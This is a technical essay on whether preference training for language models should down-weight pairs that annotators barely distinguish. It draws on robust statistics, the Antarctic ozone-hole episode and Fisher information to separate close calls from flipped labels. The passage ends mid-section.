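# Should preference training discount the pairs that people barely distinguish?

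## How preference training uses a pair, and two ways a pair can be doubtful

Preference training is a stage in building a language model where developers train it on comparisons. Someone sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and training then makes answers like that one more likely. Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. It also helps that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

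In some comparisons the annotator chose wrongly through inattention, and in others the two answers are so alike that another annotator might well have chosen differently. Researchers have proposed many training methods that give such comparisons less weight, correct them or leave them out, and some large developers already drop the close ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that the makers of the Llama 3 models kept pairs in which one response was clearly better and discarded pairs of similar responses. The worry is that if people reveal their values partly in close choices between two decent answers, a model that never trains on those choices will learn only the coarse part of those values.

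### From a click to an update

A developer feeds a prompt to the model and samples two responses. An annotator reads both and picks the better one. The dataset stores the prompt with the picked response labeled "chosen" and the other labeled "rejected". Together these form a *preference pair*. "Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred that response to the other, and both may be wrong. The annotator can also be an AI model, and Lambert reports that many teams new to this work use AI feedback instead of human data.

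To learn from the pair, a training method needs some assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Each response has a reward r, a number for how good people find it, and the chance that someone prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the rewards matters. A difference of 0 gives A a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. The *true margin* is this difference when the rewards are those of the people whose preferences the developers want the model to learn. Nobody observes it directly, but votes give an estimate. If 60% of people would pick A, the true margin is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

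In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to estimate r. Its loss on a pair, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log σ(m),

where m is the reward it gives the chosen response minus the reward it gives the rejected one. This m is the *model margin*. It is positive when the model agrees with the label and negative when the model rates the rejected response higher. Reinforcement learning then moves the language model towards responses with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

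Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the second network. They started from the solution to that reinforcement-learning problem and solved it backwards for the reward. The reward of a response y to a prompt x comes out as β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Here π is the probability that the language model gives the response, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Two responses to the same prompt share the extra term, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. That leaves

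m = β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this m to train the language model itself on −log σ(m). The loss differs from the reward model's only in where the margin comes from.

How much a doubtful pair affects training depends on the slope of the loss. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), so each pair pushes the model towards its chosen response with a force proportional to σ(−m). This factor is the *gradient weight*. It is about 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.5 at zero, and 0.95 at −3. Ordinary preference training therefore already treats pairs unequally, giving the most weight to pairs whose labels the model contradicts. Rafailov and colleagues regard the factor as important, because a naive version of their method without it can make the language model degenerate. The weighting helps when the labels are right,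 because it focuses training on the pairs where the model has most to correct, but when the labels are wrong, it pushes the model hardest where the model was already correct.

### Three example pairs

In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) print three pairs that clearly show the two kinds of doubt. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, shuffling the training order each time, and averaged the ten margins for each pair.

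In one pair, a user asks for the home address of the singer Demi Lovato. The chosen response refuses on the grounds that giving it out would be illegal and unethical. The rejected response gives an address in Los Angeles but warns that it may be out of date. The label is right, and the difference between the responses is clear, with a mean margin of 9.16.

Another user asks how to study for a test efficiently. The chosen response reads, in full, "That's a tough one." The rejected response is a paragraph of sensible advice about dividing up the material, studying daily, avoiding distractions and getting enough rest. The mean margin is −5.86. Someone with an exam coming up would almost certainly prefer the advice, so this looks like a *flipped label*, where one response is clearly better but the other is marked as chosen.

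The last user wants help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen response is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the rejected one is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The mean margin is 0.0027. A hundred people would probably split nearly evenly, which makes this pair a *close call*, a pair whose true margin is near zero. The label isn't wrong, but there is little reason to prefer it to the opposite label.

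The two doubtful pairs call for different remedies. Reverse the label on the study-tips pair and it becomes a perfectly good training example. Reverse the label on the running pair and it is exactly as uninformative as before. They also pull on the model differently. With the printed margins put into σ(−m), the study-tips pair has a gradient weight of 0.997, the running pair 0.5 and the home-address pair 0.0001. The shrug therefore gets more than nine thousand times the weight of the refusal. (The ten models had already trained on the study-tips label and still rated the pair the other way, presumably because so many other pairs favour helpful answers.)

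Even so, researchers often group the two kinds of doubt together. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the earlier report of the same work, describes "incorrect and ambiguous preference pairs" as a single obstacle to reward modelling.

### Three meanings of "hard"

The numbers above are model margins, not the results of polling a hundred people about the running routine. This distinction matters little for that pair, since anyone can read the two responses and see how alike they are. But it matters a great deal for the thousands of pairs that no researcher will read, because "hard" and "ambiguous" can then refer to any of three properties.

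| What "hard" can mean | Signal that reveals it | What may lie behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Close for people | Repeated annotation: several people label the pair and split nearly evenly | Indifference, or a real division of opinion |
| Close for the model | Model margin near zero | A close call, or a clear difference that the model has not yet learned |
| Contradicted by the model | Strongly negative model margin | A flipped label, or a correct label on which the model is mistaken |

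In DPO, the top two rows can differ widely, because a model margin near zero reflects the stage of training as much as the pair. At the first step, the language model and its frozen copy are usually identical, so every model margin in the dataset is exactly zero. By that measure, the refusal to give out an address and the question about running are equally ambiguous.

The method in *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) has this problem. It uses each label's margin, relative to a running average, to treat the label as a mixture of clean, flipped and tie, and then reinforces, reverses or neutralizes the pair accordingly. Because early margins are too weak to sort by, training begins with plain DPO. A "tie" can be a pair of similarly good or similarly bad responses, or a pair for which the current margin gives too little evidence of a direction. This is a workable engineering category, but it combines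 pairs that people barely distinguish with pairs that the model has not yet learned to distinguish. A method that neutralizes every such tie will therefore neutralize some pairs that people find clear and the model still needs to learn from.

Other researchers treat a small margin as a reason to keep a pair. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of choosing training data, each with results in its favour. One keeps pairs with large margins according to an outside reward model. The other keeps pairs with small margins according to the language model being trained, on the theory that it cannot yet tell the two responses apart. Because the margins come from different models, one rule can keep a pair that the other rejects, and the paper gives examples.

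Contradicted pairs are just as easy to misread. In another example from the same paper, the reward model that labelled the data put a wrong answer ahead of the correct one by 6.2, while the language model put the correct answer ahead by 5.5. A rule that selects pairs with the largest gap between the two margins scores this pair at 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and so ranks a labelling error among the most valuable pairs. *RE-PO* (2025) contains a similar case. The prompt calls for a single number from 1 to 14 and no other text. The chosen response begins with the correct number but continues with a long series of unrequested problems, some with wrong answers. The trained model gives that label a confidence of about 0.037.

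In both cases the model was right and the label was wrong. This is common, at least for a well-trained reward model. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 as a stand-in for human judgement, it agreed with only 16% of the labels in the group with the lowest margins. But suppose the home-address pair is scored by a model whose earlier training rewarded only giving users what they ask for. That model would rate the address well above the refusal. The pair would have a strongly negative margin, just as the study-tips pair does, and a method that discounted it would discard the correction the model needed.

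### Two questions about discounting

So the question of whether to discount doubtful pairs comes in two halves.

The argument for discounting pairs that people barely distinguish is that their labels are little better than coin tosses, so training on them pushes the model towards one response for no good reason. The argument against is that narrow choices reveal people's finer values, and even a 55–45 split is informative over enough pairs.

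The argument for giving contradicted labels less weight is that the standard loss gives wrong labels the most weight, and the harm grows with their number. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the win rate of plain DPO against a model trained on clean labels fell from 45.9% to 34.5% as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. The argument against is that a contradicted label that is right is among the most useful in the dataset, because it corrects an error the model makes with high confidence.

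Deciding how to treat one kind of doubtful pair doesn't settle how to treat the other. The value of a close call depends on why people's votes split, while the value of a label the model contradicts depends on which of the two is more likely to be wrong, and that changes as the model improves.

The case for keeping close calls also rests on the assumption that a narrow choice expresses a value. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that it always does. They cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people answer questions without holding an opinion, or form a preference on the spot from cues in the context, and they argue that this often happens with judgements about values. An even split on a moral question might therefore not reflect anyone's moral views. But their figures also give reason for caution about assuming that a discount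 only removes noise. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

### What a single choice leaves out

Much of this would be simple if datasets recorded which pairs people find close, but a single forced choice cannot capture that. Suppose that 99% of people prefer A in one pair and 51% prefer A in another. If one annotator labels each pair and picks A both times, the two labels are identical, so training will treat the pairs the same.

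Some annotators can express doubt, but training often discards it. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from early RLHF work, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. It had no midpoint, so annotators could not declare a tie, and the developers reduced the eight grades to a win or a loss before training the reward model. The Bradley–Terry model also has no outcome for a tie. Chen and colleagues quote a 1967 complaint by the statisticians Rao and Kupper that a model without ties wastes the information in "the no-preference class". Ties do carry information, because they are more common when two models are closely matched. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two language models and may call a tie, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models and 21.1% among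 closely matched models.

Asking several people about the same pair helps less than one might hope. If the population splits evenly and four annotators label the pair, all four will agree one time in eight, and the dataset will then show a unanimous preference that the population doesn't have.

Even a reliable count of votes leaves something out. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, which it calls noise, from disagreement that comes from annotators' own beliefs, which it calls signal. Both can produce the same 50–50 split. To tell them apart, one has to ask the same person twice, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives the arithmetic. Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Let μ be the average score over everyone, and let τ measure how far individual annotators' own averages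 differ from one another. Then

- two different annotators disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2;
- one annotator, asked twice, gives two different answers with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2.

The gap between the two rates is τ/2. If everyone who sees the running pair picks at random, μ and τ are both zero, and people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, half the time. If the pair instead concerns a contested moral question, and half the population firmly favours each response, strangers still disagree half the time, but nobody changes their answer, so τ is 1. With only one label per person, the two cases would look the same however many people were asked.

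Few datasets allow even the simpler comparison between annotators. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that preference datasets with separate labels from several people are scarce. One of them, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons, each with two labels from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. PRISM, another collection of human feedback, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 provides scores averaged over annotators, with no record of who gave which score. With data like PRISM and HelpSteer2, a training method can use little besides the model margin to identify doubtful pairs.

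## What robust statistics says about rejecting observations

Robust statistics is the branch of statistics that deals with how much weight to give a measurement that looks wrong and can't be taken again. John Tukey, Peter Huber and Frank Hampel built much of it in the 1960s and 1970s, and several of the losses that researchers now propose for noisy preference data borrow its tools. The theory supports giving less weight to labels that conflict with the model's predictions, but it doesn't support discounting close calls, because of what statisticians mean by an outlier.

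### How much bad data an estimate can survive

Suppose someone weighs a letter six times and gets 8, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 grams. The mean and median are both 10. If they mistype one of the 10s as 100, the mean rises to 25 and the median to 10.5. If they type 1000 instead, the mean rises to 175 but the median stays at 10.5.

The *breakdown point* measures this difference. It is the smallest share k/n of a sample's n values that an adversary must be able to change at will to move the estimate as far as they like. It is 1/n for the mean, because one value is enough, and 1/2 for the median. With six readings, changing two can't move the median outside the range of the other four, but changing three can move it any distance. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, trace the idea to Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis and this simple finite-sample version to Donoho and Huber's work in 1983.

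No estimate can tolerate a larger share of bad readings than the median if it has to move with the data, so that adding 5 to every reading adds 5 to the answer. Davies and Gather show why with a sample that contains 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, and the same three numbers with some large amount added to each. The two halves have identical patterns, so you can't tell from the numbers which half is genuine.

The limit of one half applies only when nothing else is known about the answer or the data. If someone knows in advance that the answer lies in a certain range, an estimate that never leaves that range can't break down. Davies and Gather also point out that it may be possible to recover a few data points lying almost exactly on a straight line even when 99% of the data is noise. Without outside knowledge or structure of this kind, robust methods need most of the data to be good.

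The breakdown point only covers catastrophes. For the effect of a small amount of bad data, there is the *influence function*, which Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Mix a tiny share ε of data at the point x into the distribution F, see how far the estimate T moves, and divide by ε:

IF(x) = lim (T((1 − ε)F + ε·δₓ) − T(F)) / ε, as ε goes to 0,

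where δₓ stands for data that all sits at x. For the mean this comes out as x minus the mean, which grows without limit as x moves away. For the median it is flat on either side of the centre, so a reading of 13 and a reading of 1,300 have the same effect.

### Three responses to a residual

A *residual* r is the difference between an observation and the current fit's prediction for it. In many estimators, each observation pulls on the fit with a force ψ(r), and the estimate is the fit at which the pulls cancel. The influence function has the same shape as ψ, so the choice of ψ determines how much an extreme observation can affect the estimate.

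- **Least squares** uses ψ(r) = r. The pull grows in proportion to the residual, and the result is the mean.
- **Huber's estimator** uses ψ(r) = r for residuals up to a cutoff k and holds the pull at k beyond it. An extreme observation keeps pulling, but no harder than a moderately distant one.
- **Tukey's biweight** uses ψ(r) = r(1 − (r/c)²)² for residuals up to a cutoff c, and zero beyond it. The pull rises, peaks and falls back to nothing. Statisticians call an estimator with this property *redescending*.

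With k = 3 and c = 6 for the letter, a reading 2 grams above the fit pulls on it with a force of 2 under least squares, 2 under Huber and 1.6 under the biweight. The forces are 5, 3 and 0.5 for a reading 5 grams above the fit, and 90, 3 and 0 for a reading 90 grams above it. The table shows how the fit changes as the sixth reading varies and the other five stay at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12.

| Sixth reading | Least squares | Huber | Biweight |
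|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 25 | 10.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 175 | 10.6 | 10 |

Huber's estimate is 10.6 because at that point the five good readings pull down with a combined force of 3 and the bad one pulls up with its maximum of 3. The biweight does better when the sixth reading is 100, since it returns exactly the estimate that the five good readings give alone. It is also the only one of the three estimators that a reading of 100 distorts less than a reading of 15.

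### What rejection costs

The biweight's answer of 10 in the third row depends on where the search begins. If it starts from the mean, 25, which is the obvious first guess, all six readings are more than 6 grams away, so every pull is zero and the search stops where it started. If it starts at 100, it stays there, and the typing error is the only reading that counts. Both are bad fits by the biweight's own loss, but a search that moves in small steps cannot leave them. Huber's loss is convex, so the search does not get stuck this way and reaches 10.6 from any starting point.

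Starting at 100 also causes *swamping*, where a method flags good observations as outliers. All five correct readings get a weight of zero because the fit is in the wrong place. The opposite failure is *masking*, where bad observations prevent each other from being flagged. Suppose a rule flags anything more than two standard deviations from the mean. With one reading of 100 among the five good ones, the error is 2.04 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule only just flags it. With a second reading of 100, each is only 1.46 standard deviations away, and the rule flags nothing, because the two errors have pulled the mean towards themselves and inflated the standard deviation.

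The usual remedy is to start with a fit that bad data can't pull far off. Even with the two errors included, the median of the seven readings is 11 and the median distance from it is 2, so each error is more than 44 times that distance from the median. In 1984 Peter Rousseeuw applied the same idea to fitting lines. He chose the line with the smallest median squared residual instead of the smallest sum of squared residuals, which tolerates bad points in nearly half the data. A redescending estimator can then refine a fit like this. It needs a robust fit to start from because it can only be as good at spotting errors as its starting fit.

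Robust estimators are also less precise than the mean when the data follows a clean bell curve. The median needs about 57% more observations to match the mean's precision, though Huber's estimator and the biweight can need far fewer extra observations. Statisticians commonly set the biweight's cutoff near 4.7 standard deviations, where it loses about 5% of the mean's efficiency. A tighter cutoff removes more errors but also more good data.

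### The ozone hole

People who distrust automatic rejection often bring up the Antarctic ozone hole. In May 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen steeply. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. In the popular account, NASA didn't report the fall first because its software had thrown the low readings away. Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text, says NASA's scientists told the computer to ignore anything outside the expected range.

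Statisticians passed around a version of the story that blamed robust statistics. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, tried to verify it. None of the colleagues he asked could supply any facts, so he wrote to NASA. Richard McPeters, head of the team that processed the ozone data, replied that the software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead, as possible errors, but never simply threw data out. The check was reasonable because nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983.

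When the team processed the October 1983 data the following summer, it noticed that the number of flags had risen sharply. To check whether the instrument had failed, it compared the satellite data with readings from the South Pole, the only ground station whose data it had. The station reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180, but the station's figures were wrong because its observers had taken their readings at the wrong wavelengths.

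Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, give the rest of NASA's account. New data from the South Pole confirmed the satellite's readings in October 1984, and the team submitted a conference abstract that December. They estimate that the lack of confirmation caused a delay of a few months. The software had flagged such values because it worked from 21 standard ozone profiles, covering 200 to 650 units, and couldn't reliably process anything far outside that range.

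Farman's recollection was less favourable to NASA. In an oral history interview quoted in the comments under Gavin Schmidt (2017), *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, he recalls that about 70% of the October readings carried a flag and that nobody at NASA was paying attention. Schmidt mostly accepts NASA's version and blames poor communication. Farman's group had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm its low values, but the letter went to a centre that didn't run the satellite instruments.

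NASA's account is more convincing because the conference abstract predates Farman's paper, so the case is a poor example of software discarding a discovery. It still shows why suspicious data is hard to judge. A threshold built from past readings can't distinguish a broken instrument from a change in the atmosphere, so someone has to check the readings against an independent source, which in this case was faulty. NASA could recover because it had kept the readings and its staff saw the flags pile up. A training loss that cuts a pair's weight to nearly zero gives no such warning unless the developers log the weights and someone checks them.

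### When the data is only yes or no

A preference label records only which of two responses won, so its residual, the label minus the predicted probability, always lies between −1 and 1. A mistyped measurement can produce a much larger residual, but a wrong preference label can still badly distort the fitted model if it falls on certain pairs.

Suppose a reward equals β times a single measured quality, such as an accuracy score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, fitting β to preference pairs is logistic regression on the difference in scores. If 100 pairs each differ by one point and the more accurate response wins 73 of them, the best-fitting β is log(73/27), or about 0.995. Suppose we then add one more pair in which the less accurate response wins.

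| Difference in accuracy on the added pair | Fitted slope β |
|---|---|
| No pair added | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0.534 |
| 20 | 0.155 |
| 50 | −0.003 |

A wrong label on a near-tie hardly changes the fit, but when the difference is enormous, one wrong label in 101 wipes out what the fit would learn from the other hundred. The loss on a strongly contradicted pair is roughly the slope, β, times the difference, and the fit can reduce it most easily by flattening the slope. At a slope of zero, every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, so the total for all 101 pairs is about 70. The best fit can't have a higher total loss than that, so β times the difference must stay below about 70. A larger difference therefore forces any positive slope closer to zero.

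Outliers can shrink the coefficients in a logistic regression toward zero, an effect that Chi and Scott (2018) call *implosion* in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*. In ordinary regression, outliers can instead send a coefficient to infinity. Chi and Scott illustrate implosion with 0, 5 and 10 outliers, and the fitted curve gets flatter each time. They also cite a 2002 result by Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck that, with p features, 2p badly placed outliers are enough to bring the coefficients arbitrarily close to zero, however large the rest of the dataset. The 2p count doesn't carry over to a language model, which is not a logistic regression with a handful of features. The direction of the damage still matters, because a reward model with shrunken margins makes clear pairs look like close calls.

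The classical breakdown point does not detect this failure. An estimator that always returns zero is useless, but Davies and Gather note that in logistic regression it has a perfect breakdown point of 1, because no data can make it go to infinity.

Robust versions of logistic regression do exist, and the weights they use bear directly on close calls. Let p be the probability that the fit gives to one of the two outcomes. Ordinary logistic regression counts each residual in full. Chi and Scott's method multiplies it by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.05 when p is 0.95 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. In their illustration the fitted curve stays virtually the same with 10 outliers as with none. Basu, Ghosh and colleagues (2016), in *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models*, use a family of estimators with an adjustable setting, which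 can be called a. Their weight works out as

w = pᵃ(1 − p) + p(1 − p)ᵃ.

At a = 0 the weight is 1 everywhere, which gives ordinary logistic regression. At a = 1 it is 2p(1 − p), the same as Chi and Scott's weight apart from a constant factor. At a = 0.5 it falls from 0.71 for an even split to 0.26 when p is 0.95. Increasing the robustness therefore takes weight away from observations with fitted probabilities near 0 or 1, while those near 0.5 keep the most.

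### Mistakes on easy questions

Those estimators treat surprising labels with suspicion without saying how they arise. In 1988 the statistician John Copas put the mistake into the model. Suppose the annotator's true choice follows the logistic curve, but with a small probability γ the label gets recorded the wrong way round. If p is the chance that A truly wins, then

P(recorded winner is A) = (1 − γ)p + γ(1 − p).

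The chance of a wrong label now never falls below γ, even for the most obvious pairs. This caps the loss from any single label at −log γ, which is about 3.9 if 2% of labels are flipped.

The effect on doubtful pairs is easy to work out. For the study-tips pair, whose label looks flipped, Copas's model with γ at 2% cuts the gradient weight from 0.997 to 0.12. A pair with a margin of zero goes from 0.5 to 0.48. Nearly all of the discount falls on the contradicted label. (Estimating γ is harder than using it. A steep curve with some flipped labels can fit a small dataset about as well as a gentler curve with none.)

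Psychologists who study perception met the same problem in the laboratory. An observer sees two displays and says which contained a faint flash, over and over, at different brightnesses. Accuracy climbs from guessing to near perfection, and the steepness of the climb measures how finely the observer can tell brightnesses apart. But observers blink, or press the wrong button, so they sometimes miss even the brightest flash. Felix Wichmann and Jeremy Hill showed in 2001 that a few such lapses can badly distort the fitted slope if the curve has to reach 100%. They recommended fitting

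P(correct) = g + (1 − g − ℓ)F(x),

where g is the chance of being right by guessing, F(x) rises from 0 to 1 with brightness x, and ℓ is the *lapse rate*, usually a few percent at most.

Such rare errors matter so much because a slip of the finger on an easy trial produces an answer that the model treats as very unlikely. If the fitted curve gives the observer a 0.1% chance of missing a bright flash, one miss adds 6.9 to the loss, and the fitted curve will become much less steep to reduce that loss. With a lapse rate of 2% in the model, the same miss adds 3.9. Slips do little harm on the faintest flashes, where the observer is guessing and a wrong answer is already likely, so a miss adds 0.69 with or without the lapse rate.

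An annotator's inattentive click is likewise a serious error to train on when anyone could judge the pair. It does less harm on a close pair, where a careful choice would also have been nearly random.

### When only the order matters

A developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of several responses needs it to get their order right, but not the size of each reward. Werner (2021) argues in *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* that the usual breakdown point measures the wrong thing for rankings like this. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, so coefficients can be far too large without affecting it. And if training penalizes large coefficients, as it often does, they can't become infinite, however bad the data.

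Werner calls a ranking broken when bad data reverses the sign of every nonzero coefficient, which can completely reverse the order. The *order-inversal breakdown point* is the smallest share of the data that can do this. It covers a failure that implosion leaves out, since an inverted ranking is worse than a random one. For example, the slope of −0.003 in the last row of the table of slopes looks as if the model has learned nothing, but the model ranks every less accurate response above every more accurate one.

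Building pairs from individual scores can also multiply an error. Werner studies methods that compare individually scored items two at a time, where one bad item contaminates every comparison that includes it. If developers rate ten responses and build all 45 possible pairs from the ratings, one bad rating affects nine pairs, so 10% of the ratings contaminate 20% of the pairs. If annotators judge each pair separately, a mistaken click affects only that pair.

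### What carries over to preference pairs

An outlier is an observation far from what the fit predicts. If the fit gives each response a 50% chance of winning, the residual is 0.5 in size whichever one wins. Statisticians often divide a residual by its expected spread, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted chance of winning. An even pair then always scores exactly 1, which is the typical size, while a label that goes against a 99% prediction scores almost 10. Robust statistics can therefore justify discounting labels that contradict the fit, but not close calls, because neither result of a close call is surprising. There may be other reasons to give close calls less weight, such as how little information each one provides.

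A robust loss can preserve a model's mistakes, because the residual of a pair depends on the model's margin, and a model can be confidently wrong about a pair that people find close. Suppose people split evenly over two responses, but the model has a margin of 5 between them, perhaps because it has learned to overrate long answers. Half of the labels on that pair will then look like outliers. With one label each way, the standard loss pushes the margin back towards zero with a net force of 0.99. Under Chi and Scott's loss, scaled so that both losses push equally hard at a margin of zero, the net force is 0.03, which would leave the mistake almost uncorrected. This is the same problem as with the starting fit, since discounting labels that contradict the model is safe to the extent that the model is already right about most of them.

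The guarantees also assume that most of the data follows one coherent pattern and that the rest is error. If seven of ten readings are near 10 grams and three are near 20, the biweight with a cutoff of 6, started from the median, settles near 10 and gives the other three no weight. That is right if the three are typing errors and wrong if somebody weighed two different letters, but the calculation is the same in both cases. It would also be the same if the readings came from ten annotators, three of whom consistently value something different from the other seven.

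## How much a close call can teach, and why a wrong label on one cannot be detected

Robust statistics gives no reason to discount close calls, but they might still deserve less weight if their labels taught a model almost nothing. The Bradley–Terry model lets us calculate how much a label teaches, and the result depends on why the pair is close. Some close calls are nearly worthless, while others are the best available data on how people trade one value against another.

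### The information in one label

Suppose a response's reward is a weighted sum of measurable qualities, and training has to find the weights. Let x list how far response A leads response B in each quality, and let w list the weights. The true margin is w·x, the sum of each lead times its weight, and A wins with probability p = σ(w·x).

Let y be 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 otherwise. The label pulls on the weights by (y − p)x, the derivative of its log-probability. At the true weights the pulls average out to zero over many annotators. Statisticians call their variance the *Fisher information*:

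I = p(1 − p)·xxᵀ,

where xxᵀ is the table of products of every two entries of x. Information from separate labels adds up, and more of it means a smaller error in the estimated weights. Doubling the number of similar labels halves the squared error.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a 50:50 pair, 0.24 at 60:40, 0.09 at 90:10 and about 0.018 at a margin of 4, where 98% of people agree. By this factor alone, one label on an even pair is worth about 14 labels on a pair with a margin of 4. Although each label on an even pair is as random as a coin toss, training has to learn A's share of the votes, and changing the weights affects that share most when the pair is close. Raising the margin from 0 to 0.4 moves A's share from 50% to 60%, while raising it from 4 to 4.4 moves it only from 98.2% to 98.8%.

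The other factor, xxᵀ, depends on how much the responses differ, and in what.

### Ties of similarity and ties of trade-off

Suppose that reward = candour + kindness, so both qualities have a true weight of 1. In the table, the first number in each pair is A's lead in candour and the second is its lead in kindness. The last column gives the information about the difference between the two weights, which determines whether people value a unit of candour more than a unit of kindness.

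| A's lead in candour and kindness | True margin | Share preferring A | Information about the trade-off, per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 50% | 0.0025 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 98% | 0 |

The pair (0.1, −0.1) is a tie because the responses are nearly the same, like the two questions about a running routine. The pair (2, −2) is a tie because two values offset each other. For example, a novice writer might ask about a manuscript, and A says bluntly that the plot doesn't work while B is encouraging and avoids the subject. The votes on these two pairs would look identical, but estimating the difference between the weights with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 labels on pairs like (2, −2) and 400 times as many, about 40,000, on pairs like (0.1, −0.1).

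Labels on (2, 2) would not be enough, however many there were, because people prefer a response that is both more candid and kinder whatever the exchange rate. If the true weights were 1.2 and 0.8 instead, A's share would still be 98% on that pair, but it would rise to 51% on (0.1, −0.1) and 69% on (2, −2).

A pair can also be close because the responses differ greatly in something people don't care about, such as length. Labels on these pairs are useful too, because they teach the model to ignore that quality.

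Pairs that are clearer than ties can also reveal how people trade values off. If most people prefer a response that leads by 3 in candour and trails by 1 in kindness, then a unit of candour must be worth more than a third of a unit of kindness. That pair has a margin of 2, and if the sum of the weights is already known, each label on it gives 0.42 units of information about the trade-off. A label on a pair that differs by 4 in candour and 0 in kindness, a margin of 4, gives only 0.07. Dropping the closest pairs therefore slows the learning of trade-offs, and keeping only near-unanimous pairs slows it much more.

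### Choosing which pairs to label

Annotation is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to pick the most informative pairs to label. Developers usually sample several responses to a prompt from the same model and pick two at random, according to *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024), although the choice of pairs strongly affects what the reward model learns.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes two simple alternatives. Uncertainty sampling picks the pairs on which the reward model is least confident, and maximum difference sampling picks those with the largest predicted margin, because their labels are assumed to be more reliable. Both rules use only the predicted margin, so neither can distinguish a (0.1, −0.1) tie from a (2, −2) tie. The same limitation weakens the theoretical case that Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) make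 for training on pairs with small model margins in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They point out that uncertainty about the winner peaks at a margin of zero, but it does so for both kinds of tie.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the whole formula. They treat the outputs of a reward model's last hidden layer as the qualities in x, estimate p with the current model, and choose the batch of pairs whose summed information has the largest determinant. Statisticians call this a *D-optimal design*. The determinant is large only if the batch gives information about every direction in the weights. In the candour example, two labels on (2, −2) give a determinant of zero because they give no information about the sum of the weights. One label on (2, −2) and one on (2, 2) give 0.28, and replacing (2, 2) with the less lopsided (1, 1)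 raises the determinant to 0.42.

In this calculation, moderately clear pairs are the most informative when the responses differ in only one quality. An exact tie then means that x is zero and the label carries no information, while a huge difference makes the label predictable. The information peaks at a margin of about 2.4, where 92% of people agree. Shen and colleagues compare a pair with a huge difference to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

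One study tested eight rules for choosing which pairs to label, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. For the same number of labels, reward models trained on pairs chosen by the D-optimal rule, or by a variant that takes earlier labels into account, ranked responses more accurately, and their results varied less between runs. Choosing the pairs with the smallest or largest score gaps worked less well. This supports choosing pairs that are close in score but different in content. However, the labels came from existing reward models, which don't get tired or bored when two responses are almost identical. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that with human annotators, pairs that are too similar can make labels "noisy and expensive", which is another reason to avoid pairs that are close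 in score because the responses are nearly the same.

### The limit on detecting a flipped label

The information formula assumes that each label records what the annotator preferred. Some labels may be flipped, but *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that when each pair has only one label, no one can reliably find and reverse the flipped labels on close calls.

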